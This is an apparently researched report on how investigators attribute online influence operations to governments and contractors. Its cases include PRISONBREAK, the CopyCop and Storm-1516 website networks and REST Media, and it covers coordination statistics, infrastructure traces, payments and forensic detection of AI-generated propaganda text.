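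The simple test used in the example also assumes that all links are equally popular, a limitation that *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) points out. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 links are front-page stories, and that each account takes half of its 50 links from those. The expected overlap rises to about 6.3, and roughly one pair in twenty would share ten or more links by chance, so the overlap that looked like proof would be unremarkable.

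Very active accounts also resemble one another more than less active accounts do. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, scored the similarity of accounts from 0 to 1, giving more weight to rare items than to popular ones. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both scored about 0.74 for their hashtags. Chance would produce such a score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A fixed cutoff would have flagged both pairs or neither.

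Silva and colleagues tested their method, which combines reposts, hashtags and links, on nine operations that platforms had already identified. They measured how often it ranked a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, where guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but results ranged from nearly 1 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. Many accounts left too little material to test. In a Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 accounts passed the filters. The method also does not account for shared interests, so ordinary supporters of the same cause may look coordinated.

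Timing raises the same difficulty. Accounts that repeatedly post the same link within seconds of each other look suspicious, but people also react to breaking news together and keep similar hours. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tried four definitions of what would happen by chance on 26 known operations, across seven kinds of action such as reposting and replying. Depending on the definition, between 36% and 84% of the resulting datasets fell in the range where their theory predicts detection is easy. A definition that allowed for little besides when accounts were active separated the operations best, but it also made ordinary accounts look synchronised.

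The most useful warning from Iannucci and colleagues is that the cluster diagrams common in reports on influence operations can mislead. In almost every dataset, search algorithms found a group of accounts more tightly connected than chance predicts, whether or not that group was the operation. When the researchers combined all seven kinds of action, typically 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation. They also cite a 2025 study that re-examined claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. The statistical evidence disappeared once the study included ordinary accounts for comparison. Investigators can use a cluster to decide where to look, but they need a comparison group before they can claim coordination, let alone an alliance between governments.

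### Learning from known trolls

Another approach is to train a model on accounts that a platform has already attributed. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Troll*, using only the text of posts. Their data included 358 accounts that Twitter had banned: 70 from a Russian campaign against NATO, 31 from the Internet Research Agency and 257 from a Chinese campaign about Xinjiang. For comparison, they collected 3,684 other accounts, some of which posted on related subjects.

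X-Troll adds four small trained components to an existing language model. One was trained on experts' notes about how trolls give praise, assign blame and present themselves. Two others were trained to detect propaganda and its techniques, and the fourth was trained directly on the troll labels. The system weights each component, classifies the account, highlights the words that influenced the classification and generates a short explanation.

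Tian and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of trolls caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1. With no examples from the task, the best version of their system scored 0.648, against 0.523 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. With five examples, it scored 0.717. The fully trained system scored 0.885 at detecting trolls and 0.870 at identifying their campaign.

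The system can only choose among campaigns it was trained on, which limits its use for attribution. Its labels come from Twitter, so it would reproduce any mistake in Twitter's attributions. A new contractor working for the same government might write quite differently from a known campaign, and a copycat might write much like one. The sample is also small, and the 20% that the researchers set aside for testing would include only about six Internet Research Agency accounts. All the troll accounts date from before ChatGPT, and the study does not test accounts whose operators use a chatbot to vary their style.

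X-Troll wrongly flagged a genuine user who wrote about geopolitics in abstract terms, such as "human civilization". When trolls are rare, false alarms like this can outnumber correct detections. For example, if a million accounts include 1,000 trolls, a detector that catches 90% of trolls and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts would flag 900 trolls and 9,990 genuine users.

### PRISONBREAK

In the best-documented recent attempt to trace accounts to a government using public data, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) studied a network on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their rulers. *We Say You Want a Revolution* named the network PRISONBREAK. Four of the five authors work at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The fifth, Darren Linvill of Clemson University, had found the first 37 accounts with his team, and the researchers eventually identified 53.

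The accounts had several things in common:

- Nearly all joined X in 2023, 23 of them in August, although the published list includes one from February 2025.
- They were almost silent until January 2025. Only about 0.5% of their posts came before then, and all of those were reposts.
- About half had registered with the same email domain, which X partly hides. It begins with "b" and does not match any of the best-known services.
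- At least 75% of their posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app.
- They posted mainly between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. UTC, which is a working day in Iran, Israel and much of the Middle East.
- Thirty of the 53 had profile pictures that hid all or part of the face, and many of the pictures were also on Pinterest, a photo-sharing site.

Some of these clues are weak on their own, since many people hide their faces online and real Iranians also post during the Iranian working day. But together the clues are hard to explain as the activity of a spontaneous community, especially the unusual email domain and the long silence. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, and that a professional team almost certainly ran it.

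Their case for who was behind that team rests mainly on one hour. On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch used satellite images, heat data and witnesses to date the strikes to between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. local time. The network's posts can be set against that hour:

| Tehran time | Event |
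|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account reports an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts a video of the prison entrance being hit, which is AI-generated |
| 12:06 | The earliest apparently genuine video that the researchers found on X shows the aftermath |
| 12:09 | A pro-Israel account, @TelAviv_Tehran, posts a different AI-generated video, of the prison burning |
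| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network begins urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

International news outlets republished the 12:05 video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. Within an hour of the last strike, the network had also posted a second, professionally edited video, which received 46,000 views. In other posts, the network told people that the area was safe. Iranian authorities said the strikes killed 80 people.

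Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the operators probably prepared this material in advance and so knew the attack was coming. Few people outside the Israeli government would have known. In their view, the most likely explanation is that an Israeli agency ran the network, either alone or through a closely supervised contractor.

The 11:52 post is weak evidence of advance preparation, because anyone in Tehran could have heard explosions by then. The video is better evidence, but it appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a skilled team might have generated a short clip in that time. The researchers accept this possibility but consider advance preparation more likely, partly because the edited video followed so quickly. The network had also posted at least nine items on alleged unrest on 13 June, the first day of the war. From 20 June it promoted a nightly protest chant, using a hashtag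 that reappeared in the first post about Evin. A group only reacting to the news would have had to react unusually fast more than once.

To compare explanations, Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* uses a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible culprits, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each of them:

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
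|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |
| Posts timed to match the strikes | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |
| Professional use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Could go either way |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |
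| Activity from 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump's inauguration | Fits | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Middle Eastern working hours | Fits | Could go either way | Fits some governments |
| Resemblance to other campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| The Israeli foreign minister's repost of the fake video an hour later | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |

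Citizen Lab rated the likelihood of Israeli involvement as high, American involvement as medium-high and another government's as low. These ratings seem about right, but the evidence is weaker than its ten rows make it look. Fluent Persian and good AI video are consistent with all three candidates, so they don't help distinguish between them. The first two rows largely count the same evidence twice, because the researchers inferred the prior knowledge from the timing. The minister could have reposted a video that he believed was real, as news outlets did.

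Only one row in the table counts outright against the United States. The researchers add that Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Qatar that September apparently surprised American officials, which makes it less likely that Washington knew about Evin in enough detail. The table has no column for a non-government culprit, such as a well-funded Iranian exile group, which could have hired professionals and welcomed Israel's support. The main argument against this explanation is again the timing.

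The reposts linking @TelAviv_Tehran to PRISONBREAK are also only indirect evidence of coordination. The researchers could examine 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted one of @TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Of those 83, 70 appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. But such sellers work for many clients, so the overlap may show only that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK used the same sellers. Their shared content is stronger evidence, since both posted several of the same AI-generated videos. Fittarelli and colleagues had medium confidence that the two were at least partly coordinated.

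The researchers did not claim a conclusive attribution because they lacked the profile data that only X holds. Login records or full email addresses might have shown where the operators worked, and perhaps for whom. Without them, the researchers could not determine whether an Israeli agency or a contractor ran the accounts, or fully rule out the other candidates. They sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no answer when they published two weeks later.

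### Administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan

Facebook gives outsiders some location data by listing the countries from which people manage certain pages. The campaign supporting Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged Russian cult leader, shows that such data can be accurate but may reveal little about a sponsor. OpenAI named the campaign "Trolling Stone" because its operators had attacked the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone for an unflattering article about him, commenting under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music.

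The operators also used six Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. They filled the pages with short general news items and placed articles defending Rudnev among them. One page, *El Horizonte*, gave an editorial address in Argentina. Facebook showed the administrators' locations for four of the six pages. Three had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and the fourth had administrators in Pakistan and Uruguay.

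OpenAI's own data pointed to the same places: it judged that parts of the activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other parts probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The agreement between the two companies' records is good evidence of where the operators were, but weak evidence of who wanted the work done. Nothing suggests that the governments of Uruguay, Armenia or Pakistan cared about a Russian's arrest in Argentina, and the user in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire business. Most of the other users prompted in Russian, and the content served Rudnev's interests, so a supporter of his is a more plausible client than any of those three governments, though OpenAI did not name a client.

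In "No Bell", a few of the pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, and Ukraine would be unlikely to sponsor such material, so the administrators' locations alone do not identify the sponsor.

### X's country labels

In late November 2025, about five weeks after Citizen Lab published its findings, X added an "About this account" panel that shows the country or region where an account is based, the date it joined and its username changes. X infers the location from the account's IP addresses over time, according to Social Media Today. Users can show a region instead of a country but cannot turn the location label off. X exempts government accounts with a grey check mark, so a rumour that the label placed the US Department of Homeland Security's account in Israel was false.

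The labels immediately showed that an account called @American was based in Pakistan and that one describing itself as a "Patriot Voice for We The People" was in Eastern Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, had found several popular accounts that claimed to belong to politically minded Americans but were based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. Many people took this as proof of foreign influence operations.

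Some of X's location labels were wrong. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an outdated process for estimating locations. He also acknowledged errors in the country of origin shown for some older accounts, whose owners had used VPNs or devices that routed traffic through another country. X warns in a disclaimer, quoted by Axios (2025), that "recent travel or temporary relocation" can affect the result. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that three NBC journalists were listed in places they had recently visited.

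An accurate label can also mislead. X labeled one man's account as connected through the United Kingdom's app store, and the Israeli government included the account among those it called fake Gazans. The man responded with a video of himself in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to study in London. An app store setting may record where someone opened an account or bought a phone years ago.

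In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 accounts whose profiles claimed a US location and an interest in US politics. For half of them, X's label gave a location outside the United States. Before the labels appeared, the accounts with mismatched locations had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the matching accounts, but they leaned no further to the left or right. They were also more likely to have changed their usernames and to use a VPN.

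After the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than expected from the trend among the matching accounts. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues suggest that Americans who have really moved abroad are more likely to be in Europe and would have less reason to cut back. This evidence is indirect, since nobody checked where the users lived. By the time of the study, X had also suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the others, but the researchers could not tell whether the suspensions came before or after the labels.

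These findings fit a commercial explanation at least as well as a political one. Linvill and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that most people abroad who pose as Americans are probably after money. Posts that provoke anger attract clicks, and influencers based in the United States can earn more. State operatives could still hide among these people or hire them. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as a warning sign, not as grounds for punishment.

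The labels may also endanger honest users. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that they could expose journalists and activists who have fled their countries, and criticises X for not publishing the criteria behind them. The account of a dissident who uses a VPN for protection may now carry the same notice as a covert operator's, saying that the location shown may be inaccurate. Linvill considers the labels most useful for accounts that investigators already suspect, such as that of a supposed supporter of Scottish independence whose label showed a connection through an Iranian app.

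## How do websites, servers and payments tie a campaign to an organisation?

To put a false news site online, an operator has to register a domain name, rent server space and install publishing software. These steps leave records with outside companies, and many of those records are public. Operators who run dozens of sites tend to reuse servers, templates and files to save time. Infrastructure overlap means that two sites or campaigns share such resources.

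| Trace | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | When someone registered the site's name, through which company, and sometimes who they were | Privacy services hide the buyer, and old records may name a previous owner |
| Historical address records | Which server addresses a site has used, and when | Two sites may have used one address years apart |
| Security certificate (the file that lets a browser connect securely) | Which sites someone set up together | Some hosting companies put unrelated customers on one certificate |
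| Shared server | Which sites run from the same machine | A commercial server may hold thousands of unrelated sites |
| Analytics or advertising code | Which sites send visitor data or advertising income to the same account | People copy pages with the code still in them, and web developers reuse code for different clients |
| File metadata | Editing dates, software, usernames and folder names | Anyone can alter it, and a freelancer may work for several clients |

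Investigators look for several traces that agree, because a single one may be a coincidence, as *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) warns. A shared server is stronger evidence when fewer sites use it. A commercial server with 5,000 sites contains about 12.5 million pairs of sites, almost all of them unrelated. If a private server has only three sites, the person who rents it probably put them all there.

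VIGINUM (2024), the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported that five "Pravda" sites aimed at different Western countries had the same registration date, address on a server in Russia, page structure and outside links. Independent publishers would be very unlikely to match on all of these.

### Overlaps that mean little, and one that means a lot

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) found no evidence that several Turkish news outlets had a common operator, despite overlaps in their server addresses. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, checked the outlets while investigating Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants fabricated stories about Ukraine and pro-Western politicians. Storm-1516's accounts had promoted the outlets' articles. Three of the outlets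 had used the same server address, but one of them appeared there on a single day in February 2022, more than a year before the other two. The other shared addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a huge number of unrelated websites and hides the addresses of their own servers.

Ownership records can also point to the wrong people. Two Armenian sites in the same investigation had once belonged to a media company and a travel agency. Their registrations were no longer visible after 2019, and in late 2025 somebody registered both names again through an intermediary. The media company confirmed that it had no connection with its old site after February 2019. An investigator who relied on the older record would have wrongly accused the company.

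Shared code may identify a developer. Silent Push (2025), a security company, found the same technical fingerprint on many disinformation sites aimed at Moldova and on Absatz, a Russian propaganda outlet. The company thought one developer had most likely worked on both. That connects the two projects, but the developer could have had a different employer for each.

DFRLab found much stronger evidence of common control in 18 Armenian-language sites that another research group had attributed to Storm-1516. Only some of the sites shared a server, but all 18 used random-looking image names drawn from the same unusual set of letters and digits. DFRLab could not reproduce the pattern with any public naming tool it tried, and did not find it on 43 other Armenian news sites. On 13 May 2026, the same image file appeared on 15 of the 18 sites within about 45 minutes, under a new style of name, and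 none of the 18 used the old style again. The sites almost certainly shared one publishing system. DFRLab cautioned that this evidence does not by itself identify the operator, or even show that the sites belonged to Storm-1516.

### Twelve news sites and one visitor counter

CopyCop is a network of false news sites that publishes and promotes Storm-1516's stories. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, treats the two as one operation, while VIGINUM considers CopyCop a separate network that serves several Russian operations. The sites pose as local papers under names such as "The Boston Times" and fill their pages with real news stories that a language model has rewritten with a political slant. On one site, more than 90 articles still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative position against President Macron's policies.

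Researchers at Clemson University first connected some of these sites to DCWeekly, an existing disinformation site. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) added technical evidence. DCWeekly shared a security certificate with a site called Clear Story and with a web address that ran Matomo, a program for counting visitors. Matomo numbers each website it tracks. Recorded Future sent the program requests with different numbers, and the program accepted only those from 1 to 12. Recorded Future then matched each number to a site by examining the requests the sites sent. DCWeekly was number 1, and "The Miami Chronicle" was number 3.

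The shared Matomo installation is better evidence than a shared Google Analytics code, which anybody can copy from one page to another, because only someone with administrator access could have added sites to it. Recorded Future also found a server behind Cloudflare's protection, on the network of a Moscow telephone company. The server displayed the title "The Boston Times" and had previously hosted an imitation BBC site that attacked the BBC journalist Mike Wendling. Recorded Future concluded that the same people almost certainly owned all twelve sites.

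The link to a named person is also public. DCWeekly's reported owner was John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Wendling had covered him for the BBC. After The New York Times wrote about the new sites in March 2024, Dougan said he owned them but denied they were part of a Russian operation. The technical evidence supports his claim of ownership. The twelfth site on the visitor counter was a forum with three active accounts, one under Dougan's online name, "BadVolf".

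The infrastructure provided little further evidence. A server in Moscow shows where somebody rented a machine, but a foreigner living there might well rent one for himself. In May 2024, Recorded Future judged that the network was very likely operated from Russia and aligned with its government, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the state provided strategy, support or oversight.

### From Dougan to military intelligence

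On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin, and on its director, Valery Korovin (*Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, 2024; text reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*). The Treasury described the centre as an affiliate of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said a GRU officer directed Korovin and his staff to carry out operations against the 2024 US presidential election.

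The Treasury stated that the GRU had paid the centre and a group of "U.S.-based facilitators" to build and maintain a server for generative AI tools and to keep at least 100 websites running. It said the GRU had also helped pay the rent for the apartment where the server stood. The centre had its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. Details like the rent suggest that American officials had seen payment records or private messages, but the Treasury published neither. Outsiders can confirm that the false sites existed, but they cannot verify the payments.

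The notice does not name Dougan. The Gnida Project, a research group that tracks Storm-1516, believes that the phrase "U.S.-based facilitators" almost certainly refers to him, although he lives in Moscow. The Washington Post had reported in October 2024 that Dougan and the centre worked under the guidance of Yury Khoroshenky, an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, as the Gnida Project recounts in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. The link between Dougan and the centre therefore rests mainly on press reports, and the link between the centre and the GRU rests mainly on government assertions.

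In May 2025 VIGINUM published a study of 77 Storm-1516 operations through its parent body, France's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN). VIGINUM confirmed that Dougan and people from Dugin's circle were involved, but called Khoroshenky only "a potential officer" of the GRU's Unit 29155. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day, attributed all 77 operations to Russian actors.

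During the French election of 2024, a copy of the website of Macron's coalition offered voters €100 for their support. VIGINUM found that the fake site used two server addresses that it also connected to an imitation Berlin weekly. Another CopyCop site had addresses only a few numbers away, which is weaker evidence than shared addresses because a hosting company may give neighbouring ones to unrelated customers. But VIGINUM attributed the fake coalition site to CopyCop's operators with high confidence, and Microsoft and Recorded Future reached the same conclusion.

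By September 2025, Recorded Future had become much more confident about the state's role. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), it judged that Dougan very likely ran the sites with support from the centre and the GRU. It cited the Treasury and The Washington Post for the GRU's part, so its judgement should not count as another independent confirmation.

Recorded Future found new evidence of an AI server. One of Dougan's web addresses briefly displayed a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own machines. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script for running such models. Artefacts in the published articles pointed to uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) later found support for the Llama family in the texts. This evidence makes the Treasury's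 account of a private AI server more credible, but it does not show who paid for the server.

### What later evidence added

The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running a network of false websites, and Russia awarded him a state medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The medal is evidence that the Russian government valued his work, but weaker evidence that it ordered the work, because states also reward volunteers.

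In April 2026 Ukrainian intelligence told Bloomberg that Unit 29155 had paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinated the operation, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). This agrees with the Treasury's account, but outsiders cannot tell whether Ukraine had its own evidence or relied on information from allies. Ukraine is also the operation's main target and has an interest in exposing the GRU.

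Documents leaked in 2026 from the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind the Doppelganger operation, pointed to another part of the Russian government. They included chats that the Gnida Project believes were captured from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. Zakharova sent an unidentified contact a report on "successes in Armenia", which covered a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a mansion in Marseille.

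Recorded Future had found that story on a CopyCop site in May 2025, before the leak. If the chats are genuine, a Kremlin official was handling reports on a campaign that outsiders had independently traced to the network. The Gnida Project concluded that Storm-1516 at least coordinated with her. It also inferred that her contact, who used the name of the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, was probably connected to the GRU, because the two discussed sabotage operations in Western countries. It considers the GRU's exact role unclear.

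Researchers also disagree about whether Dougan still runs the websites. The Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he had done so since the start of 2025, although it recognised his voice in one campaign's video. Recorded Future's case for his continued involvement includes this chain:

- It found that 35 new sites posing as American news outlets were almost certainly on one rented server.
- The same server hosted the African edition of "Truefact", an invented fact-checking organisation.
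- Truefact's German edition was on a server in Russia that almost certainly hosted several of Dougan's personal projects.

The two Truefact editions are strongly linked, because whoever owns a domain controls the addresses under it. The last link, from the server to the man, is the weakest. Truefact's editions went online in July 2025, so somebody in the network was still using the Russian server then, but it could have been a colleague who had the password.

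The operators have also become harder to trace. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) noted that CopyCop had changed its American hosting, probably in response to publicity. Two years later, DFRLab examined a newer group of sites aimed at Armenia and found that no two shared a server address, a certificate or a tracking code. It linked ten of them mainly through a commercial WordPress theme, unusually similar page structures and, on some sites, stray Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian. These similarities suggest a common builder. The theme also fits CopyCop's habits, but anybody can buy it, and the evidence does not lead to Dougan the way the visitor counter did in 2024.

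### The money that outsiders can see

Payments can show who controls an operation more directly than servers can. Smith and colleagues consider financial records among the strongest evidence for attribution, but investigators often need legal powers or a company's cooperation to get them. Outsiders usually learn about a payment when the recipient admits it or somebody leaks the paperwork, as happened with Politology's budgets.

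The Storm-1516 payments that outsiders have confirmed are small and went to people who spread its stories. According to the SGDSN report, the owner of an American X account admitted that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin activist, had paid him $100 to post a false video about Haitians voting illegally. Boikov had reportedly paid him about ten times. Boikov is an Australian citizen who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022. The news site The South African acknowledged receiving about €620 through an intermediary for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

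Both payments identify somebody close to the recipient, but neither shows where Boikov or the intermediary got the money. Boikov's residence in a consulate makes official support more plausible, but it doesn't show that the Russian state paid him. So far, the only published claims that trace the operation's money to the GRU come from governments and intelligence services.

DFRLab found that at least seven accounts promoting false stories about Armenia belonged to a network of commercial marketing accounts that had promoted Storm-1516 before Hungary's 2026 election. The overlap suggests the operators hired the same sellers again.

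### A folder named after Rybar

REST Media appeared in June 2025 as an anonymous investigative outlet and soon attacked Moldova's pro-European government ahead of the September election. Investigators traced it to Rybar, the pro-Russian network in OpenAI's "Fish Food" case. Some of the technical traces linking REST Media to Rybar are weak, but one is very strong.

REST's owners hid their identity by registering the domain through Njalla, a privacy service that legally owns the domains its customers use, so the public record named one of Njalla's companies. They also used Cloudflare, which concealed the server's address. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) describes how the researchers found the address with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The server belonged to VK Cloud, a large Russian hosting company. Rybar's map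 website was in the same block of 4,096 addresses, but this is weak evidence of a link because any VK Cloud customer might be in that block.

DFRLab then looked at the software for transferring files to the servers. Of 26,483 Russian websites on VK Cloud, only 12 used a program called Pure-FTPd, including two that belonged to Rybar and one that belonged to REST. DFRLab argued that separate owners would be unlikely to choose the same unusual settings. But all 12 sites, including a women's forum with no apparent connection to Rybar, had the same settings, which may come with the program or with a common installation package. The rarity of the program is still a modest clue that Rybar and REST are linked.

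The metadata in REST's pictures was far more revealing. Four images contained a file path with a subfolder called "REST" inside a folder named after Rybar. Somebody had evidently prepared REST's material on a computer with a Rybar folder. A freelancer with both as clients might have such folders, and a forger could have planted the path, but ordinary web hosting would not produce it by accident.

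Other metadata was less informative. DFRLab found the same creation time, 16:37:02 on 11 April 2025, in 54 images, with a time zone three hours ahead of UTC. It took this as evidence of work in Russia, but Moldova, Romania and Ukraine are also three hours ahead in April. Since all 54 images contained REST's logo, the repeated time probably came from one file that the designers reused. The Cyrillic letters in REST's web addresses are also ambiguous, because Serbian, the language of REST's claimed home, uses Cyrillic too. A graphic with an internal title in Russian is a better clue.

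According to the Gnida Project's *Disinformation update*, REST acknowledged that members of its team had attended a Rybar workshop in Belgrade in 2024, and that Rybar's team had helped with infrastructure and content management and given "practical assistance". This admission makes it very unlikely that the file path was planted. REST denied that Rybar influenced its editorial decisions, and the technical evidence cannot disprove this, because one organisation may lend another a server without telling it what to publish. The "Fish Food" comments about REST show a Rybar-linked user promoting the outlet but not editing it. REST's domain stopped working around 31 October 2025, and the Gnida Project thinks Njalla probably took it down.

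Linking Rybar to the Russian state requires another kind of evidence. The EU has sanctioned one of Rybar's founders, Mikhail Zvinchuk, partly for his role in President Putin's working group on military mobilisation. Rybar is officially funded by donations, but the US State Department has said it received money from Rostec, Russia's state defence conglomerate. This evidence does not show that a Russian official commissioned REST.

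### What a warrant can add

Legal powers can fill some of these gaps, as an earlier American case shows. On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 X accounts that a Russian network ran under invented identities, many of them American. The operators had used AI-assisted software called Meliorator to create and run these identities. They registered accounts on X with email addresses from the two domains.

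An outside researcher could have looked up the domains but not the full registration emails. With a warrant, investigators can obtain such records and compare them with what other companies hold about the same customers. In court papers, the FBI said a team led by a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had developed the software. It also said that an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had set up a private intelligence organisation in early 2023 to use the network, with approval and money from the Presidential Administration. The Justice Department also considered the payments for the domains violations of American money-laundering law.

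The FBI's affidavit gives readers more to examine than the Treasury's notice about the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, because an agent had to swear to the facts and persuade a judge that there was probable cause. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and nobody argued the other side. The public version withholds the names of the RT employee and the FSB officer, which makes it harder for outsiders to check who they were and whom they answered to.

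## Can AI-generated text reveal who produced it?

Investigators sometimes have only the text, with no login records, server or leaked invoice. They can often show that a large collection of articles was machine-generated. Identifying the model is harder, and knowing the model rarely reveals who used it.

If four commercial models have 100 million users each, identifying which one produced an article narrows the possible users from 400 million to 100 million. That provides 2 bits of information, while identifying one person among 400 million takes nearly 29. Identifying the model narrows the search much more when very few people have access to it, such as when an organisation trained it for its own use.

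### Signs of a machine

Most detectors work in one of two ways, as Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*. Some use a language model to score how predictable the text is, because machine-generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are trained on labelled samples of both. Both kinds do much worse on text from unfamiliar models. DetectGPT (2023) scored 0.92 on text from its own scoring model but only 0.6 on text from another model, where guessing would score 0.5. Mao and colleagues designed their detector to cope better with unfamiliar models and subjects, but investigators still rarely know in advance which model an operator used. A correct detection is also weak evidence of deception, since many honest writers use chatbots.

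Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 websites in the CopyCop network. For comparison, they took 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

The researchers' most direct evidence is traces of the operators' instructions left in the articles. They had a language model check every article for such traces, and it flagged 238, about 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 included the generating model's comments on its task. Another 81, mostly on one site, claimed expertise, such as 30 years of experience in some field. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

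One article, about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a ten-point checklist of instructions and a note on how the text met each of them. The instructions included:

- rewriting the source article in French
- removing references to other media
- condemning President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership
- writing positively about President Putin

Another point called for a focus on France's economic problems "if mentioned", with a note beside it that the source article did not mention them. Whoever wrote the list evidently meant it for many articles.

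The CopyCop articles differed from ordinary journalism in ways that would be expected if the operators used similar instructions throughout. On average, 11% of the sentences in the CopyCop articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the French press. The CopyCop articles were also more negative. Nearly 10% of them shared over half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

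These averages are weaker evidence than the leftovers. Human propagandists also quote little and write negatively, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the political aim. The number of leftovers is approximate because nobody checked the flagging model against human readers. One example of stray English, an invitation to subscribe by email, is also stock text on many WordPress sites. Still, the checklist and the comments are hard to explain without a language model. Icard and colleagues give no error rate for individual articles, and an article without leftovers may also be machine-made.

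### Testing for Llama

Recorded Future had already linked CopyCop to uncensored versions of Llama 3. Icard and colleagues tested this link by asking language models to improve texts. Models tend to change machine-written prose less than human prose, so if a Llama model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than the press articles.

The researchers gave both collections to seven models, with seven prompts such as "Improve this text in French". They counted the character changes needed to turn each original into its rewritten version and divided the count by the length of the longer text. They subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. A 1,000-character article that needed 300 changes would score 0.7 if the new version was no longer than the original.

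All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less, as predicted. Mistral and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, did too, and the difference was largest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues conclude that the test supports the Llama attribution and suggests that Mistral models may also have been involved.

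The result is compatible with Llama, but the test responded most strongly to an unsuspected model, so it cannot single out one family. The effect was also small. The choice of collection accounted for only about 2% of the variation between articles, so the test would be of little use for judging a single article. The method can only compare models that researchers think to try, and each took an average of 95.5 hours of processor time. The login page and the script that Recorded Future saw on Dougan's systems are better evidence for Llama.

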